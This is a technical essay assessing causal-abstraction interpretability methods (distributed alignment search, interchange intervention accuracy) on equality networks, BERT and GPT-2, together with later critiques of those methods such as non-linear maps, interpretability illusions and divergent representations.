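After layer 3, the network only computes weighted sums of the neurons and picks the label with the higher sum. Rotating the layer doesn't change this. The lead of "true" over "false" is still a sum of three parts: one from the left equality's coordinates, one from the right equality's, and one, c, from everything else. Let L₌ and L≠ be the left part when it comes from a matching and a mismatched pair, and let R₌ and R≠ be the same for the right part. With the base fixed, the algorithm requires

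L₌ + R₌ + c > 0
L≠ + R≠ + c > 0
L₌ + R≠ + c < 0
L≠ + R₌ + c < 0

The first two lines add up to a positive total. The last two add up to the same total, but it has to be negative. At least one of the four lines must therefore fail, so IIA cannot exceed 75% on balanced inputs. The same argument applies to the model with only the left equality.

Layer 2 is more informative because the one layer of neurons after it is enough to compare two stored equalities. DAS could have scored 1.00 there but got no higher than 0.67. The network may have largely combined the equalities by then, or it may still have both in a form that no rotation can separate.

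The search may also have missed something in the later layers. For the left equality at layer 3, brute force reached 0.57 and DAS only 0.50. Any set of whole neurons is also available to DAS, given enough coordinates, so a perfect search should have done at least as well. (This assumes that the brute-force scores, which the paper also prints for BERT, belong to this task.)

### Do the results hold up?

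Reporting the best of three runs on the training swaps matters much less here than it did for BERT, where it was a serious weakness. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles and a rotation of 32 has 496, while DAS trained on 640,000 swaps for each high-level model, so the rotation could memorise very little. Taking the best run is also defensible when the claim is that a good alignment exists, since finding one is enough to support it.

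Small differences between the high-level models are hard to interpret because DAS can miss coordinates that would score well. In the smaller network, DAS reached 1.00 for both equalities but 0.90 for the left equality alone, using 8 coordinates per variable each time. The first search included swaps of the left equality by itself, so its coordinates for that equality should have scored nearly 1.00 in the second search too, but the second search didn't find them. The paper notes that the model with both equalities had the best alignments, but a network that stores both equalities necessarily stores the left one.

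The researchers later repeated the experiment with pyvene, a software library for changing the internal states of networks, and published it as a tutorial. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe the library and its built-in DAS operation in *pyvene*, but report no equality scores. Because the same group reran the experiment, the repeat mainly checks the code.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent check in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They trained their own networks with 16 neurons in each of three layers, ran each search with ten random seeds, and scored it on held-out swaps. With linear maps like those in DAS, they found a similar pattern, in which scores for the equalities dropped substantially at layer 3 and the score for the first-object model stayed around 50%.

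When they replaced the rotation with a more flexible map, a small reversible neural network, the drop disappeared and both equality models scored close to 100% at every layer. Sutter and colleagues infer that many conclusions about where a network stores a variable depend on assuming a linear map.

At layer 3, though, the network can only add up the values there, and no sum can compare two equalities, so the flexible map must compute part of the algorithm. To score well, it must extract the left equality from the source and the right equality from the base, compare them, and build a state that produces the correct label. The high score shows that layer 3 still contains enough information to recover both equalities, but not that the network compares them after layer 3. Maps this flexible can also score well on untrained networks.

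Even with the flexible map, the first-object model still stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because further experiments indicated that the hidden states encode the first object. That finding fits the view that the network keeps some information about w after the comparison. It also makes the failed splitting test weaker evidence that the network has lost the objects.

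### When do networks learn sameness?

Other recent research examines which networks learn to recognise sameness at all. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) covers networks that process images. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) study single pairs in a network with one hidden layer, where they can work out much of the mathematics.

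They begin with a hand-built solution that needs only four hidden units. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two objects, its output is

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|

and the network answers "same" when this is positive. For identical objects, the second term vanishes and the answer is always right. For two unrelated objects, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% when ρ is 1 and about 94% when ρ is 10. The units behind the second term subtract one object from the other, so they too hold a graded difference.

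Whether a trained network learns such a solution depends on how much its hidden units change during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call *richness*. In rich training, the units came to resemble the hand-built ones, with each weighting the two objects either in nearly the same way or in nearly opposite ways. These networks could generalize to new objects after training on relatively few. In "lazy" training, the hidden units stayed close to their random starting weights. Those networks could still learn the task but needed many more training objects, and the number could grow with the square of the length of the object vectors.

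Tong and Pehlevan examined weights and accuracy but did not swap states or study two pairs. Still, their results are a reason not to generalise too quickly from the 2023 experiment, which used one trained network of each size. If another network with the same layers and perfect accuracy had undergone lazier training, a rotation might find no equalities in its first layer.

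## Could the same tests find an algorithm in a network that does not run it?

DAS searches over a vast number of rotations, so the 2023 paper also tested it on untrained equality networks. These had random weights and got 50% of the answers right, no better than guessing. If DAS had found the two equalities in them as well, its perfect score on the trained network would be little evidence that the network had learned to compute them.

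### Searching networks that have learned nothing

In small untrained networks, DAS could not raise IIA. The researchers then kept the input at 16 numbers and widened the hidden layers, and IIA rose once the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* attributes this rise to the additional random structure that DAS can search in wider layers, and concludes that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure".

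That is reassuring about networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, the sizes in the main experiment. But the wide networks didn't compute the equalities either, and DAS still made progress on them. A rotation of 1,600 neurons has nearly 1.3 million adjustable angles, compared with 120 for 16 neurons. With that many, a search can find directions that happen to change the output in the right way.

A high IIA is evidence that a network runs an algorithm only if a network that doesn't run it would probably have scored lower. The more alignments a search can try, the more likely it is that a network without the algorithm would score just as high.

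BERT's CLS vector has 768 numbers, and the researchers report no such check on an untrained BERT. The equality results can't replace that check, because what counts as a wide layer probably depends on the input, and a sentence is very different from a list of 16 numbers.

The early searches had far less freedom. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues chose among 36 whole vectors and had no rotation to adjust. An untrained BERT would probably also give almost every sentence pair the same label, so hardly any swaps would change its output and few cliques, if any, would count.

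### When the map does the work

A rotation is only one way to re-describe a network's state. The 2023 paper's definition of a distributed swap allows any invertible function, meaning one that never gives two states the same description. The researchers used rotations because more flexible functions are hard to search for, and they doubted that networks would need them.

Sutter and colleagues proved what happens without that restriction. Their theorem covers every swap that takes its values from real inputs, and it has five assumptions:

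- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one neuron, with at least one left over in every layer.
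- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, but the theorem requires both to give the same answers.

A lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gives each of four inputs a number and then looks up the label for that number. A researcher re-describes each number as a word relation and the presence or absence of "not":

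| Number | Input | Relation | "Not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pug runs / A dog runs | forward | absent | entailment |
| 2 | A dog runs / A pug runs | reverse | absent | neutral |
| 3 | This is not a pug / This is not a dog | forward | present | neutral |
| 4 | This is not a dog / This is not a pug | reverse | present | entailment |

Suppose the base is input 3 and the source is input 2. Replacing the base's relation with the source's gives "reverse" with "not" present, which is the description of number 4. The network looks up number 4 and outputs "entailment", as INFER predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, although the network never compares two words or reverses anything. All of that structure is in the researcher's map from numbers to descriptions.

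With more complicated algorithms, a swap may produce a combination that matches no real input. The map can then convert that combination into an unused state that leads to the predicted answer. The assumption about answers guarantees that such states exist.

The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments with rotations, because a rotation can't rearrange states this freely. But it does mean that the evidence from those experiments depends on the restriction to rotations. Someone who claims that a network runs an algorithm because DAS scored 100% is also assuming that networks store variables along straight directions.

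It also doesn't affect the early BERT studies, because a swap that replaces an entire vector gives the network the source's vector no matter how that vector is described. Sutter and colleagues say that early causal abstraction methods assume that information lines up with individual neurons. The swaps in the hand-built adder do assume this, but the BERT swaps assumed instead that the replaced vector contained the variable and nothing else important.

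### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They applied their reversible neural network to the first layer of untrained equality networks. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% for the model with both equalities. As the equality network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

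They then tested Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, IIA was 100% for models of every size before any training.

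A network that fails a task cannot have perfect IIA, but only because IIA includes swaps in which an input receives its own state. With 1,000 inputs, these self-swaps make up 0.1% of the million ordered pairs, so a random sample would contain few of them. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task because its definition of abstraction includes runs without swaps.

This suggests checking swaps in which the base and source have the same value for the variable. Such a swap shouldn't change the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If an untrained network scores close to 100%, its wrong answers must often become right after these swaps. The map must cause that change, since the network couldn't answer correctly without it.

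In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour rotations but say they can't justify the intuition formally. IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotations may have learned some of the task themselves.

### Does testing on new inputs help?

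A map that only memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. For example, the map for the lookup table above has no description for an input about sparrows and birds. Sutter and colleagues found this kind of failure in the name task, where IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

On the equality task, however, testing on new inputs was not enough to rule this out. The scores above 80% came from held-out swaps, and the objects were random vectors, so the map couldn't have memorised them. The first layer of an untrained network contains a scrambled copy of all four objects, so the map had probably learned to unscramble and compare them itself, a general procedure that also works on new objects.

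Testing on held-out inputs therefore shows whether the map has memorised its training examples, but not whether the map, rather than the network, has learned the algorithm. A better control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design and compare the scores. Another is to train the map on arbitrary labels, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes. Sutter and colleagues note that Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts had already adapted this control to causal tests in 2024.

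None of the early studies used a map that could memorise anything, although Geiger and colleagues chose the inputs in each clique by looking at the results of their swaps.

### Directions that work only when someone swaps them

Even a rotation can produce the right output in an unexpected way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

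Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. One can swap each unit separately, or swap the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally:

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h1 from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Combined direction from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

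The last swap raises h1 + h2 from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The change to h1 does not affect the output, but the change to h2 adds 4 to it. The swap succeeds as fully as swapping h3, although h2 never carries a signal in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences with two names like those above. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name comes first, and that the layer-8 MLP contributes little. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the running vector, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the running vector. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores. (For the running vector, this meant the part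 ignored by three heads that copy the correct name.)

| What the swap replaces | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
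| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% in the middle column means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part of the direction, and swapping all the hidden units had no such effect. In the running vector, removing the ignored part made little difference.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. They recommend searching in places that all later computation must pass through, especially the running vector, and checking the result in other ways.

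### The reply from the Stanford group

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as discoveries about how the network works, because the network really does respond to them. (Geiger is also a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticise.)

One of their arguments is that h3, the obviously correct unit in the copying network, also fails the test. Removing the ignored part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along this remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

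This calculation is flawed because the remainder has a length of 0.45 instead of 1, which shrinks the swap. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output back to 5, although a footnote suggests it would make h3 look worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it. The test swaps that direction in both cases, so the example can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

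Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the scores. The misleading direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, while GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right. By the usual standard of IIA, DAS had failed to find the variable in the MLP. Their own search gave a similar 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the running vector. They also show that a swap can remove half of a model's preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

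Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer. Three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. That is a good reason to study weak effects, but a researcher who reported only IIA would not have mistaken this MLP for the place where GPT-2 stores the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues also ran their test on facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and scored it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only a high-level model that always returns the source's answer, and that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others. The objection is fair for the facts experiment but doesn't apply to the one with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence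 templates. The main tables in the 2023 DAS paper also report scores on the swaps used for training, so they don't meet Wu and colleagues' standard.

Whole-vector swaps avoid the problem with misleading directions because they can't combine an ignored part of the source with an inactive part of the base. In the copying network, replacing all three units gives the state (5, 0, 5), which a real input produces, and h2 stays at 0. The 2020 and 2021 studies of BERT swapped whole vectors, so this objection doesn't apply to their results.

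The 2023 results are more vulnerable to this problem, but probably not seriously. In BERT, DAS searched the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues found the method reliable. In the smaller equality network, 16 neurons feed into another 16, so every direction usually has some effect on the next layer. Searching a place that all computation passes through doesn't fully rule out the problem, though, because the hidden layer of the copying network is also such a place.

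### States that no real input produces

Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary swaps can have the same odd geometry. In the copying network, h1 and h3 are always equal, so even the correct swap of h3 creates the state (1, 0, 5), which no input could produce. This raises a broader worry that does affect the early studies.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such states are almost unavoidable when a swap replaces part of a vector. Suppose the real states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The source state (1, 0) and the base state (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with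 the coordinates.

Grant and colleagues, who include Potts, also measured the effect in language models, using three methods that included a version of DAS. The altered states differed from real states more than real states differed from one another. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. An altered state is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from real ones, but harmful if the difference sets off computation that never happens in ordinary runs, because the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

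In the hand-built adder, H1 and H3 are equal in every real run, so swapping H1 alone creates a state that no input produces. This is harmless because H3 has no effect on the output.

The strange state would mislead the test if the network also subtracted the gap between H1 and H3 from its output. The gap is always 0 in real runs, so the network would still add correctly. But putting H1 from (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) would make the gap 6, and the output would be 6 instead of 12. The test would reject H1, although the network does add x and y first. Swapping H1 and H3 together would give 12 again.

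In BERT, each whole-vector swap inserts a vector that a real sentence produced, but the resulting row of vectors is new to the model. For example, the vector above "dog" from "A dog runs" may end up in a row where every other vector comes from "This is not a tree / This is not an elm". If BERT then outputs "neutral", it may have used the new word relation, or the mismatch may have caused that output. Such mismatches could also cause some failures outside the cliques, so the cliques could understate as well as overstate how closely BERT follows the algorithm.

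Geiger and colleagues didn't measure how unusual these rows were. Cliques give some protection against swaps that merely disrupt BERT's processing, but a clique contains only inputs whose swaps all succeeded, so it can't show how often swaps outside it caused such disruption.

Grant and colleagues propose training learned alignments with a penalty for states that stray too far from real ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering behavioural accuracy. Whole-vector swaps have no alignment to train, so researchers would have to measure the divergence and leave out the swaps that diverge most.

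*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, automates a check of this kind. It records each component's average state and how its values vary together, then measures how far a swapped state lies from that average, relative to normal variation. By default, it flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged state "pernicious" if the swap has at least 10% of the effect it could have had, and harmless otherwise.

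A distance threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary state, because the typical distance is about 28 for a vector of 768 numbers that follows the assumed bell-shaped distribution. A large effect also doesn't prove that a swap is misleading, since a successful swap of a genuine variable should have a large effect. Comparing swapped states with held-out real states from the same location would give a more sensible threshold.

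### Several algorithms in one network

The objections about maps and directions mostly concern methods that search within a vector. Méloux and colleagues found a problem that doesn't depend on such a search, since the two algorithms fitted their XOR network using ordinary groups of neurons.

A network could compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combining the results. It could also check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then return true if either check succeeds. These procedures have different intermediate variables, but a network with spare neurons may contain both. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and then interpreting them. They found many such parts and several valid interpretations of each.

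Limiting the permitted alignments is therefore not enough to single out one algorithm, even when the limit is whole neurons, the strictest choice in common use. Testing on new inputs wouldn't help either, because the tests already covered all four XOR inputs.

This result might be less extreme on a larger task. Four inputs give only 16 ordered pairs for each variable, so there are few chances for two algorithms to make different predictions. The equality task has many more pairs, and there the test rejected one correct algorithm, which stores only the first object.

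Comparing rival algorithms in this way is the most useful part of the defence. The 2023 researchers recommend ranking rival high-level models, especially when none of them scores 100%. A ranking can show that the test was able to reject a candidate, but not that the best candidate is the only possible explanation, since someone may later propose a better one.

By this standard, the 2021 study of BERT is weaker than the equality study. Its best algorithm did only slightly better than the next best one, even though the study used only whole vectors. The 2020 study tested only INFER, so nobody knows how large a clique another algorithm would have produced at the same location.

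Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique, since two algorithms that both work may be equally useful to someone who wants to predict or control a network. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the copying network, which they compare to computing x − x + x. There are two correct descriptions of how such a network copies x.

This answer is reasonable when the claim is that a certain algorithm can describe a network. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the network uses that algorithm instead of another. For example, INFER and a procedure that compares how general two words usually are could both predict BERT's labels on most of MoNLI, but it matters which one BERT follows when "dog" is the more specific word.
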